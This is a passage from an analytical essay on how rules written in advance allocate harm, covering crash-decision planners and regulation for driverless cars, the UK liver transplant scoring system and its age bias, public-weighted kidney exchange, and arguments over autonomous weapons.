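| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5 m/s (17 mph) | hits the wall | hits the pedestrian |
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | hits the pedestrian | hits the wall |

At the higher speed, each profile produces the opposite result. Hitting the wall would now seriously endanger the passengers, so the "altruistic" car runs over the pedestrian. Hitting the pedestrian or the other vehicle would now have severe consequences for people who rank above the passengers, so the "egoistic" car sacrifices its passengers.

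Each profile follows its definition, but a buyer who chose one by its name could get the opposite of what they expected in the most dangerous crashes. This is because the limit is sharp. Just below it, the altruistic car gives the passengers' safety no weight compared with the pedestrian's, and just above it, the car gives the pedestrian's safety no weight, so a small error in measuring speed could reverse the decision. A planner that added up weighted risks would also switch decisions, but only where the options had nearly equal weighted risk.

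Evans and colleagues intend their design as a framework and leave the ranking open. Their example ranks people partly by age, which most people in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted cars to ignore. A ranking that distinguishes only between pedestrians, cyclists and people in vehicles avoids that objection but has much less effect on the car's choices.

### Learning crash choices from people

All these designs need somebody to write down weights or rankings. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried instead to train a program from human feedback, much as companies train chatbots. People pick the better of two responses, a "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and the program learns to choose what the reward model scores highly. In this study, the program had to choose between keeping going, swerving left and swerving right in 200 written crash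 scenarios.

After training with human feedback, the program chose the option with the fewest casualties in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers trained it directly on a reward they had designed instead, that figure peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that people reward self-sacrifice more than saving the greater number, and that the program faithfully learned "ethics" as people practise it.

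The evidence for this is weak, partly because the feedback came from only two students. The trained program also never swerved left, although doing so would have caused the fewest casualties in half of the scenarios, so always swerving left would have scored about 50%. A preference for self-sacrifice would not explain why the program avoided one side of the road. It seems more likely that the training partly failed, and the paper describes the reward model as overfitted to noise in the preferences. The experiment still illustrates a practical danger. If a car learned its crash choices this way, its makers might not be able to tell a moral preference from a training error.

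### What is known about commercial cars

Much less is public about the planners in cars that people ride in. Geisslinger notes that companies such as Waymo and Cruise have published reports on their safety methods, mostly voluntarily. But because Waymo has not published the penalties it uses in training, an outsider cannot tell how much a cyclist's risk counts relative to a passenger's in its cars, or whether the company thinks of the question in those terms.

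Publishing the software might not help if the planner is learned. Anyone can look up $w_E$ in the Munich planner and argue about it, but a learned planner may contain nothing that corresponds to it, only millions of parameters that together determine how the car drives. The planner still distributes risk through how much room it gives cyclists and how fast it approaches crossings, but perhaps nobody chose that distribution. Geisslinger accepts that disclosure works only for software that people can interpret.

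The alternative is to infer the rule from the car's behaviour. Suryana and colleagues suggest working backwards from a trajectory to the weights that would have led the car to choose it. They based their overtaking scene on a real case in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road. The software may give great weight to road markings, or its training data may simply have included few examples of overtaking on such roads, and one drive isn't enough to tell which.

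Geisslinger proposes testing cars in a standard set of scenarios chosen to bring the principles into conflict. This would work for a learned planner as well as for one with written rules. But he found that his selfish and combined planners took almost the same path in any single scenario and that the difference appeared only over the whole set. A tester would therefore have to run thousands of scenarios to find out whom a car favours, and run them again each time the company retrained the model.

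## Should one rule bind every car, and what does the law require?

The manufacturer, the owner or the state could set the weights in a planner like the Munich one. Gogoll and Müller want the state to impose a single setting on every car. Their argument, as Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) summarise it in *The Ethical Knob*, is that owners who could choose would bring about a result that society does not want, and that a compulsory setting that minimises harm is in society's considered interest. The argument's conclusion is that cars should, at least sometimes, sacrifice their own passengers to save more people.

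The hypothetical town shows how the first claim works. All 100,000 people ride and walk equally often, and ten times a year a car must kill either its one passenger or three pedestrians. Suppose everybody owns a car and chooses its setting. Each year you have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the passenger in such a crash and a 3 in 10,000 chance of being one of the pedestrians. Your own setting decides what happens to you as a passenger, and other people's settings decide what happens to you on foot. Your yearly risk of death is then:

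| Your car | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect passengers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimises deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Protects its passenger | 0 | 3 in 10,000 |

A car that protects you cuts your risk by 1 in 10,000, whatever the others do. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone's risk is 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a compulsory setting is one way out of it.

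The argument depends on who is in the crashes. If every crash forced a choice between one pedestrian and one passenger, everyone's risk would be 1 in 10,000 under either rule, and selfish settings would leave nobody worse off. The argument also depends on how many people ride. As the earlier calculation showed, if only 20,000 of the 100,000 ride, riders are safer when every car protects its passengers. A compulsory rule would then protect non-riders from riders. That may be a better reason for having one, but Gogoll and Müller's argument that the rule benefits riders themselves would no longer hold.

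Most users of driverless cars today are taxi passengers, so the players in the game would be the taxi companies. Each would be tempted to attract customers by promising to protect them. A company that was the only one in its town would be less tempted, because many of the pedestrians around its cars would also be its customers.

### An owner's control

Contissa and colleagues would let the user decide, with an "Ethical Knob" that has three settings. The altruistic setting puts other people first, the impartial setting counts everyone equally, and the egoistic setting puts the passengers first. A user could turn the knob towards egoistic when a child is on board, for example.

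Their reasons are mainly legal. A driver who stays on course and kills several pedestrians because swerving would kill her can often plead necessity. This defence generally requires a present danger of serious harm that she did not cause and cannot otherwise avoid, and a proportionate response. A programmer who makes the same choice for her is in no danger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would accept a program that kills many people to save one passenger. They think the defence may be available if the passenger chose the setting, because her own life is at stake.

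This seems doubtful, because someone who sets the knob at home faces no present danger and has time to think about the people her choice may kill. Contissa and colleagues accept that setting the knob in advance also removes another of the driver's defences. When the passenger is safe and the car can hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, a driver may say that she merely let the car carry on. Someone who decides beforehand cannot say this, so Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths in this case wherever the knob is set. Their proposal therefore contains a compulsory rule of its own, which would send the taxi onto the pavement.

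The knob could also turn continuously. Let $x$ be the weight of the passenger's life and $1-x$ the weight of another person's. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability $p$, and going straight would kill the other person with probability $q$, the car swerves when

$$x\,p < (1-x)\,q.$$

With $x = 0.6$, $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$, the left-hand side is 0.30 and the right-hand side is 0.36, so the car swerves. If $q$ falls to 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.28 and the car goes straight, although an impartial car would still swerve. Suppose a user values her own life 99 times as much as anyone else's. Her car will go straight and kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose her to a 2% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the necessity defence would cover this, and want legislators or courts to limit how selfish a setting may be. Gogoll and Müller would in effect set that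 limit at $x = 0.5$, so both groups would have the state restrict owners' choices, but they disagree about how much.

Contissa and colleagues also expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings, which could change owners' incentives. Suppose courts award $5 million for each death. In the town, an owner who chooses protection causes 0.0003 expected deaths a year, so the fair extra premium is $1,500. In return she avoids a 1 in 10,000 risk to herself, worth $500 if she also values her life at $5 million. Most people would decline, but someone rich enough to pay $1,500 for that reduction would buy it, and the pedestrians would bear the risk. Berkey feared this would happen if safety depended on wealth.

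### May the state choose?

The German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) describes a highly automated car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could choose whether to drive over the cliff or risk killing the children. In the automated car, somebody else has made that choice for the person inside. The commission saw a danger of the state "acting in a very paternalistic manner" by prescribing the correct answer. It also held that nobody may impose on a car's user a duty to sacrifice his own life for others.

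Paternalism means restricting people for their own good, so this objection applies best to Gogoll and Müller's claim that a compulsory setting serves its users' interests. Even there it is weak, because people in a prisoner's dilemma may want a rule that binds everyone, including themselves. It hardly applies to a rule that protects the children. They have not chosen the car's setting either, so an egoistic setting also imposes someone else's decision about their lives on them.

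*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and compulsory ethics settings, on grounds of duty and of consequences, and concludes that cars should have none. But even a car without an ethics setting has a crash rule that affects people, and if neither the owner nor the state chooses that rule, the manufacturer will.

### The German commission's rules

The transport minister appointed 14 people to the Ethics Commission, including a former constitutional judge, a bishop, philosophers, lawyers, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. They agreed on 20 rules, three of which deal with unavoidable harm.

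Under Rule 7, a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. The commission realised that such damage could cause wider harm, such as an oil spill if the car hit a road tanker, or a power cut across a city. It still preferred this simple rule because engineers could not build a better one.

Under Rule 8, decisions between one human life and another depend too much on the actual situation for anyone to program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. Rule 9 nevertheless sets limits on such programs:

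- Cars may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who do not.

The ban on offsetting seems to contradict the permission to reduce the number of injuries. The commission explains that the victims are unknown when engineers write the program. If the program reduces every road user's risk equally, it was in everyone's interest, including the people it later harms. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination.

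This is the ex ante argument in an official document, with the very strict condition that a program reduce every road user's risk "in equal measure". A program that halved a cyclist's risk and cut a passenger's by a tenth would fail that condition, even though both would benefit. Since real road users' chances differ, hardly any crash rule would meet it exactly.

The Ethics Commission also refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classified every killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong. To explain how a manufacturer could still lawfully sell one, it argued that a death caused by an airbag that inflates improperly is also a wrong, but that the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to reduce such risks. The comparison works for a car that fails to detect a pedestrian, but not for one that mounts the pavement to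 save two people, because that car is doing what its engineers designed it to do.

The members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in danger. They thought it reasonable to demand the action that kills the fewest people, but asked for further study. For the taxi, Rule 9 clearly protects the woman on the pavement. Choosing the barrier would reduce expected deaths from 0.81 to 0.60, but it would impose on the passenger the kind of sacrifice that the commission says nobody may demand. So the rules probably favour braking, although a lawyer could argue that the permission to reduce injuries supports choosing the barrier.

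### Necessity and unknown victims

A driver who kills one person to save others may have a defence. It is a justification if she did nothing unlawful, and an excuse if she acted unlawfully but should not be blamed, perhaps because she was terrified. Under Rule 8, a driver who kills someone in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully, but is not necessarily culpable. An engineer working at a desk cannot claim that she was terrified, so she needs a justification if her program kills someone.

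Section 34 of the German Criminal Code justifies an offence committed to avert an imminent danger if the interest protected substantially outweighs the interest harmed. In the case of the two motorcyclists, a car could lawfully swerve if one rider would otherwise die and the other would suffer only bruises. It presumably could not if the risks of death were 50% and 30%. Most German criminal lawyers also refuse to add lives together, so in their view the woman on the pavement is not outweighed by the two pedestrians in front of the taxi, and would not be even if there were ten. People endangered by bad luck must normally bear the danger themselves, though they may shift more of it onto somebody who helped to cause it.

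Santoni de Sio's *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (2017) reaches a similar result from Anglo-American law. Contissa and colleagues report that he rejects utilitarian programming on the grounds that the law does not generally let anyone kill an innocent person to save others.

These doctrines need a default, a way to tell who is in danger before anyone intervenes. In the 1970s the German jurist Harro Otto showed how difficult this can be with a case in which a careless pedestrian steps in front of a car while a motorcyclist is following too closely behind. If the driver brakes, the motorcyclist will die, and if she does not, the pedestrian will. Many lawyers hold that a duty not to kill takes priority over a duty to rescue. On that view, braking is an act that kills the motorcyclist, so the driver would have to run the pedestrian over, which is absurd. The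 default is even less clear for software, as with Hübner and White's "no action".

The hardest precedent for programming cars to reduce casualties is a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision allowing the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. A member of the commission, interviewed in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, says that cars are different because the plane contains identifiable people, whereas a general program to reduce casualties is written without knowing who the victims will be.

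But the provision on hijackings was general too. Parliament passed it without knowing which plane anyone would hijack or who would be on board, and the court still struck it down. The commission member could reply that a minister would have had to give the order while those passengers were in the air, whereas nobody gives an order when a car crashes. If a programmed car stands in for a person, as Frick thinks, the judgment seems to apply to it. If only the decision to program the car needs justifying, as Francis and Karhu think, the cases differ because no human being acts at the time of the crash, rather than because the car's programming is general.

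Not knowing who the victims will be therefore does little by itself to justify a program. Legislators write criminal codes without knowing whom they will affect, and those codes still forbid the surgeon to kill his patient. A driver who steers onto a pavement usually does not know who is standing there, and that gives her no defence. A program could be justified if it improves the prospects of each person it may affect, as the commission required. Lawyers who refuse to add lives together could consistently accept such a program, because each person would be weighing only her own risks. They would have no reason to accept one that makes some people safer by endangering others.

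### What the rules in force require

Germany passed its Act on Autonomous Driving in 2021. Hölzer lists three requirements in the act for a car's accident-avoidance system. Its designers must aim to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid a risk to one human life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. These requirements leave out the commission's sentences about offsetting victims and protecting the uninvolved, and none of them covers the number of people at risk. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, credits Germany with leading the world on self-driving cars, but describes the act's treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

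According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), EU rules on type approval determine whether a company may put a kind of vehicle on the market, and member states can add limits on where and how it may operate. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles repeats the German ban on weighing personal characteristics. It adds that a car may not treat the lives of people outside it as less important than those of people inside. This rules out strict passenger priority and appears to rule out the Ethical Knob's egoistic setting.

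In 2020, by contrast, an expert group advising the European Commission doubted that anyone could regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It recommended that the car's response should follow from the way it distributes risk all the time, and that cars should reduce the inequality between vulnerable road users and others. These recommendations, which are not binding, are close to what the Munich planner is designed to do.

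The most specific text is UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 cars that keep themselves in lane and ask a human to take back control when needed. Hölzer points out that a request made moments before a collision is useless, so the car has to decide for itself, just as a Level 4 car does. The car may swerve only if it meets the three conditions described earlier, one of which is that swerving is at least as safe as braking. UN negotiators have since drawn up a wider regulation for automated driving systems, which relies on each manufacturer to show that its system is safe.

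Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. These must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without them. The act does not rank potential victims. A fleet could meet an average standard like this while making cyclists slightly less safe, unless the principles guard against it.

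The US federal road safety regulator listed ethical considerations in its 2016 guidance for makers of automated cars but left them out of the 2017 version. Federal standards mainly cover equipment and crash protection, such as brakes and airbags, while states set most driving rules.

The table applies each text to the taxi, as if all of them covered it.

| Text | Binding | What it implies for the taxi |
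| --- | --- | --- |
| German commission, 2017 | no | not the pavement, and probably braking |
| European expert group, 2020 | no | depends on how the car weighs risks |
| German act, 2021 | yes | reduce harm, without saying how to compare the three options |
| EU regulation, 2022 | yes | no priority for the passenger |
| UN Regulation 157 | where adopted | brake |
| British act, 2024 | yes | no specific answer |
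| US federal rules | yes | no specific answer |

### Rules that software can follow

Leon Sütfeld, Joshua Bronson and Lando Kirchmair argue that the German and EU rules hardly constrain cars. Their abstract appears in *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025), a seminar announcement from SAFER, a Swedish traffic safety centre. They applied the rules to three traffic scenarios in which ethical, legal and practical claims conflict. They say legislators wrote in abstract language for human readers and ignored the fact that a car perceives its surroundings incompletely and predicts them only with some probability. If regulators do not translate the rules into numbers and logic, they argue, manufacturers will, and private companies will then be making ethical decisions that affect public safety.

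The UN's condition that swerving must be "at least as safe" as braking shows how much the translation can matter. If $R_i$ is person $i$'s risk, an engineer could program the condition in either of these ways:

$$R_i^{\text{swerve}} \le R_i^{\text{brake}} \ \text{ for every } i \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_i R_i^{\text{swerve}} \le \sum_i R_i^{\text{brake}}.$$

Mounting the pavement cuts total risk from 0.81 to 0.51, so it passes the second test, but it fails the first because it raises the woman's risk from zero to 50%. Another of the UN conditions forbids a swerve that causes a collision with someone in the car's predicted path, which would also rule out mounting the pavement here. But if the woman had only a 1% chance of being hit, a programmer would need to know whether a manoeuvre "causes" a collision that will probably not happen, and the condition, as Hölzer states it, includes no threshold.

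A regulator could set a precise rule, but precise rules have their own problems. If the rule forbade manoeuvres with a predicted risk above 1%, a company could make a forbidden manoeuvre legal by adjusting its software to predict 0.9% instead of 1.1%, so the regulator would have to check the predictions too. A sharp limit can also reverse a car's behaviour over a trivial difference, as in Evans and colleagues' example with the wall and the pedestrian.

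Testing what cars do, as Geisslinger proposes, avoids some of this. The Ethics Commission suggested that a neutral body keep a central catalogue of scenarios and use it to develop common standards and acceptance tests. It also wanted an independent public agency to collect lessons from accidents. A regulator with such a catalogue could require, for example, that a car's risk to cyclists stay below a stated figure over 10,000 simulated journeys, whatever software it runs. That rule would be precise enough for a car to fail, and legislators would have to choose the figure.

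Paulo and Kirchmair also say in their book that regulation "needs to talk to code". They want rules for machines to differ from rules for people, to constrain companies while leaving room for better technical solutions, and to take account of place, time, responsibility and probability. They also want guidance on how to balance these demands. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, agrees with most of the list but finds it too brief to use. He notes that the same book defends trolley cases by treating probabilities as morally irrelevant, but later includes "probabilities matter" in its advice to regulators. It does not explain how much moral weight a probability should have before the outcome is known, or how to compare injuries of different severity.

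Hölzer adds that legislators must decide how much unequal treatment to accept when its cause is technical. A ban on weighing people by age does not help a child whom the sensors detect half a second late. A rule for code would have to state how much later a car may detect a child than an adult, and how fast it may drive past a school given that delay.

His own default, to brake and not swerve, is easier to write and test than any rule that compares victims. An inspector can put a dummy in the road and measure how hard the car brakes and whether it leaves its lane. But a car could pass that test and still approach every crosswalk too fast, so a regulator who adopted the default would still need a separate rule for the seconds before the emergency.

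## Does the same reasoning hold for medical systems and weapons?

The argument that a crash rule can benefit everyone in advance depends on several facts about road traffic. Engineers write the rule without knowing whom it will affect, and most people near the cars could either gain or lose from it. Nobody has time to interfere during a crash. A few pedestrians might step out more boldly if they knew a car would always swerve, but most people would probably walk and drive much as before. Organ-allocation software and autonomous weapons also follow rules written earlier, but they differ from cars on all these points.

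| | Driverless cars | Liver allocation | Autonomous weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the rule's author know who will be affected? | no | partly, since people are already waiting | seldom by name, often by side or place |
| Do those people have similar chances of gaining or losing? | roughly, if most of them ride | only before anyone falls ill | no |
| Can a person still intervene? | not during a crash | yes, within limits | depends on the weapon |
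| Will people act differently because they know the rule? | a little | doctors and patients may | enemies will |

### Ranking patients for a liver

Since 2018 the UK has used a Transplant Benefit Score to rank most adults who are waiting for a liver. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a liver from an adult donor whose brain stem has stopped working goes through roughly these steps:

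1. The transplant service first offers it to "super-urgent" patients and a few other priority groups. If surgeons can split the liver, part of it may go to a child.
2. If the liver is still available, software picks one of two lists at random. It has a 90% chance of picking the list for chronic liver disease and liver cancer, and a 10% chance of picking a list for less common conditions, where patients are ranked by waiting time.
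3. On the main list, the software keeps the patients whose blood group suits the liver and whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's.
4. It predicts how long each of them would live with this particular liver and how long without a transplant. The prediction uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age and blood tests, and six about the donor and the match. The difference between the two is the patient's score.
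5. The service offers the liver to the patient with the highest score. Her hospital has 45 minutes to accept, and if it declines, the offer goes to the next patient.

The random choice between the lists resembles the weighted lottery that Scharding recommends, because the 10% reflects the smaller group's share of new patients. So lotteries between people who need the same thing are already in official use.

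The score has a limit that matters a great deal. The developers had little data on what happened to patients after five years, so the predictions stop there. Let $S_1(t)$ be the patient's chance of being alive $t$ days after receiving this liver, and $S_0(t)$ her chance without a transplant. The score is then

$$\int_0^{1826}\bigl(S_1(t)-S_0(t)\bigr)\,dt,$$

which is the number of extra days she can expect to live over the next five years. Anything she gains after that counts for nothing. Two invented patients show the effect:

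| | Years without transplant | Years with transplant | Full gain | Gain within five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient aged 35 | 2.5 | 25 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Patient aged 62 | 0.7 | 12 | 11.3 | 4.3 |

The younger patient would gain twice as many years, but the older one gets the liver.

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned the service that this would happen. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, quote the warning and cite a 2024 study that confirmed the bias. The researchers modelled the scores of 1,808 people assessed for transplants in Edinburgh. Patients over 60 and patients aged 25 to 49 were equally ill by the standard measures, but their scores were very different:

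| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Because of the cap, predicted survival with a transplant is nearly the same for both groups, so the score mostly measures how soon a patient will die without one. Giving priority to the people closest to death is a respectable principle, but the service adopted the score to measure benefit as well as need. The predictions may also be wrong, since the data on waiting patients are biased and the follow-up is short.

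The Financial Times reported a liver specialist's claim that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority. The transplant service replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 in other ways. So the claim was too strong, although about two thirds of these younger patients got livers without the score. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

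A separate fault affected people with cancer. The developers had used different data for patients with and without it, and the resulting models predicted that a patient would live longer without a transplant if she had cancer than if she did not. The score therefore rated her need for a liver as lower, and cancer patients rarely received one through the scoring system for most of the first three years. Narayanan and colleagues point out that nobody could have found this fault by reading the list of inputs.

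These faults do not show that the scheme did more harm than good. Fewer people died on the waiting list in its first two years than before. The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 6% to 12% of adults, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. The review period includes the pandemic, so the comparison is rough.

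The service updated the model's estimates in October 2022, partly to correct the problem with cancer. The cap is harder to fix without longer records. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), several patient charities asked for outside experts to check the calculation and for the service to publish it clearly. A formal review followed. PSC Support's *NLOS* responds to a draft that recommended no longer counting age as an unadjusted variable, making the score reflect need and quality of life, and giving patients a way to appeal. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that the service would move on to implementing it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) mentions work on how the recommendations would affect patients' chances, but the policy in force from October 2025 still includes age in the old way.

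Under the old heart transplant rules, children came behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and urgently ill children waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults. On 2 December 2026 the transplant service announced that, from the following week, these hearts would often go to children first. It expects the number of children's heart transplants to rise by a third (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026).

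### Letting the public set the weights

The liver score was meant to measure a medical quantity, whereas *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, used the public's answers about whom to favour. A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor with the wrong blood or tissue type. If your brother's kidney suits me and my sister's suits you, we can swap. Software searches a pool of such pairs for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and often finds several sets that tie for the most.

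Freedman's group first asked people which facts about a patient should count. They then described imaginary patients who were 30 or 70, who drank rarely or heavily, and who were otherwise healthy or had had cancer, which makes eight profiles. People chose between two patients at a time. From their answers the researchers calculated a weight $w$ for each profile, so that the chance of someone choosing profile $i$ over profile $j$ was about

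$$\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}.$$

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank had a weight of 1. An otherwise identical 70-year-old had a weight of about 0.07, so the formula predicts that 93% of people would give the kidney to the younger patient. A 70-year-old heavy drinker who had had cancer had the lowest weight, about 0.003.

In each round, the software still arranged as many transplants as possible, and it used these weights only to choose between equally large sets of swaps. In simulations, this clearly changed who received a kidney. Patients with favoured profiles were matched more often than under the unweighted version, and those with the lowest weights were matched less often. The results depended on the order in which the weights ranked patients, and hardly at all on the weights' exact size.

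That is partly reassuring, since small errors in the survey would not change much. But a patient in the lowest group loses nearly every tie, even if the public's preference against her is slight. A lottery weighted by the survey answers would have given her some chance. Age and drinking also raise different problems. Everyone who lives long enough is 30 and later 70, while heavy drinking is partly a choice and partly an illness. If patients knew that drinking counted against them, some would drink less and others would lie to their doctors.

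The result also shows little agreement about how age should count. These participants strongly favoured the young, the liver score in effect favoured the old, and most people in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted cars to ignore age.

### What can we tell the patient who loses?

Sarah Meredith was 31 and had cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions when she discovered by accident that a score would determine whether she got a liver. Narayanan and colleagues recount her story from the Financial Times. Her own liver doctors knew little about the score, none of them could override it, and she could not appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, it repeatedly told her she would not understand.

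The transplant service probably could not justify the score to her by saying that the rule gave everybody the best prospects when it was written, before anyone knew who would lose. Someone with an equal chance of being either of the two invented patients above would live 12.85 more years on average if the liver went to the younger one, and 7.25 if it went to the older one. A person who wanted to live as long as possible, and did not know at what age she would fall ill, would reject the cap.

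The first claim is doubtful too. Meredith was in her mid-twenties when the scheme began, and people are born with cystic fibrosis, so she was never equally likely to develop liver disease at 35 or at 62. The charity PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. Many of them already had it when the service wrote the rule. The service may not have known these patients' names, but the charity had told it which kind of patient would do badly.

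This differs from the medical robot, whose programmer could not tell which of the three patients the drug would kill. The case is even clearer for adults waiting for hearts in December 2026, who were on the list when the rule changed and whose chances fell from one week to the next. Nobody can tell them that the new rule was in their interest. The service would have to say that the old rule was unfair to children and that adults had no claim to keep an unfair advantage. That seems a good answer, and it does not depend on anyone being ignorant of how the rule would affect them.

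A rule set before anyone falls ill is also easier to justify because it stops doctors from favouring patients they like or whose families complain loudly. A patient who loses out can check that she was treated like everyone else with the same test results, but only if she can see how the score works, so transparency is part of the justification. PSC Support argues that patients need a tool for calculating their own priority before any appeal can work.

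The service also has less to justify than the makers of the medical robot or a town that buys an ambulance that will not stop. It lets one person die by giving the liver to another, but it does not kill anyone. A surgeon with one liver and two patients is allowed to give it to the patient who will gain more, so the software only does what a person would be allowed to do. The case therefore does not challenge the Reduction to Acts Thesis, and the dispute is about what counts as a fair distribution.

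A crash is over in seconds, whereas patients may wait for months, so doctors can review a case before it is too late. Hospitals already choose who receives most livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, which PSC Support calls a lifeline for people whom the score disadvantages. Giving hospitals more discretion would help these patients, but it would also bring back some of the favouritism that a fixed rule prevents. An appeal to a panel with published criteria looks like a better compromise than leaving the decision to each hospital.

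### Who benefits from an autonomous weapon?

Suppose an army expects 100 of its soldiers and 50 civilians to die if it takes a town. If it sends autonomous weapons instead, it expects ten soldiers and 60 civilians to die, so the total falls from 150 deaths to 70. A carmaker with figures like these could say that it had lowered everyone's risk, if everyone was equally likely to be in each position. The army cannot say this to the civilians, because their risk has gone up by a fifth and none of them will be among the soldiers it saves.

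In the hypothetical town with driverless cars, a rule that sacrificed passengers was in riders' interest only if enough of the town rode. In war, the people at risk usually do not "ride" at all. The ex ante argument works for them only if the weapon lowers their own risk, for instance because it identifies targets more accurately than frightened soldiers do. Even then, the comparison has to include how often the army attacks. If the weapon kills a fraction $f$ fewer civilians in each attack, and the army launches $g$ times as many attacks, civilians are safer only if

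$$g\,(1-f)<1.$$

If a weapon kills 40% fewer civilians per attack but the number of attacks doubles, total civilian deaths rise by 20%, because $2\times0.6=1.2$. This is a real possibility, since an army that risks none of its own soldiers has less reason to hold back.

The usual justification for killing enemy soldiers, however, is that they pose a threat, and it does not depend on whether the war improved their prospects. So a defender of autonomous weapons does not need the ex ante argument for enemy soldiers, only the premise that a machine may do what a soldier may do in the same situation. This premise is half of the Reduction to Acts Thesis. The main objections to autonomous weapons conflict with it, because they imply that it can be wrong to have a machine kill someone whom a soldier may kill.

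### Reasons and responsibility

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make such an objection in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They first argue that nobody can write down moral judgement as a list of rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes get things wrong. Their second argument is meant to apply even if a machine one day matches human judgement, which they accept might happen. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys every law of war and kills only legitimate targets, but most of us think there is something wrong with what he does, because he kills for the wrong reasons. A soldier who felt nothing and killed for no moral reason would be troubling too. An autonomous weapon resembles that soldier, since it cannot act for moral reasons.

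Purves and Jenkins also co-wrote the chapter by Talbot and colleagues, which holds that robots are not really moral agents. If so, it is odd to complain about a robot's reasons. Francis and Karhu would call the complaint a category mistake and look instead at the reasons of the officer who sends the weapon. An ordinary missile has no reasons either, and we do not object to it on that ground. Purves and his co-authors need to say that the officer's reasons cover the missile's target, which she chose, but not a target that the software selected later. That is plausible when she has little idea whom the weapon will find, but much less plausible when she sends it to destroy tanks on an empty plain.

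Even if acting for the wrong reasons is a moral defect, we have to ask how serious it is. If a human soldier killed someone's daughter by mistake, it would be hard to tell her family that we had chosen the soldier for having better motives, when a machine would have been less likely to make that mistake.

Robert Sparrow objects to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) because he thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs a column of soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned everyone that the system could choose wrongly, and they cannot control what it learns. The commander did not choose the target and could not predict the choice. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong,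 much like using child soldiers, who are too independent for their officers to control but don't understand enough to answer for what they do.

The obvious reply is that the commander is responsible because she took the risk. Officers who order long-range shelling do not know exactly where each shell will land, but we still hold them responsible for the result. Sparrow thinks that holding the commander responsible becomes unfair as the weapon's choices depend less on her orders. That seems to me a reason to blame her instead for using a weapon whose behaviour she could not predict.

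 That is a fault for which she can fairly answer, so the gap in responsibility may be smaller than Sparrow thinks.

### Are humans the problem?

The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller defends autonomous weapons in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He thinks critics who object to a machine "deciding" to kill are treating it as a person. He argues that a human programs the weapon and determines which kinds of people and objects it will attack. He accepts that nobody can know every target in advance, but says this is also true of older weapons and practices, such as soldiers firing into an area to find out whether an enemy is there. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) quotes him at length and replies to him.

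Heller also lists biases, from overconfidence to stereotyping, that lead soldiers to misjudge what they see. On obeying the laws of war, he writes that "humans are the problem, not the solution". He thinks the basic fault of objections based on duty or dignity is that they would forbid autonomous weapons even if those weapons killed fewer civilians.

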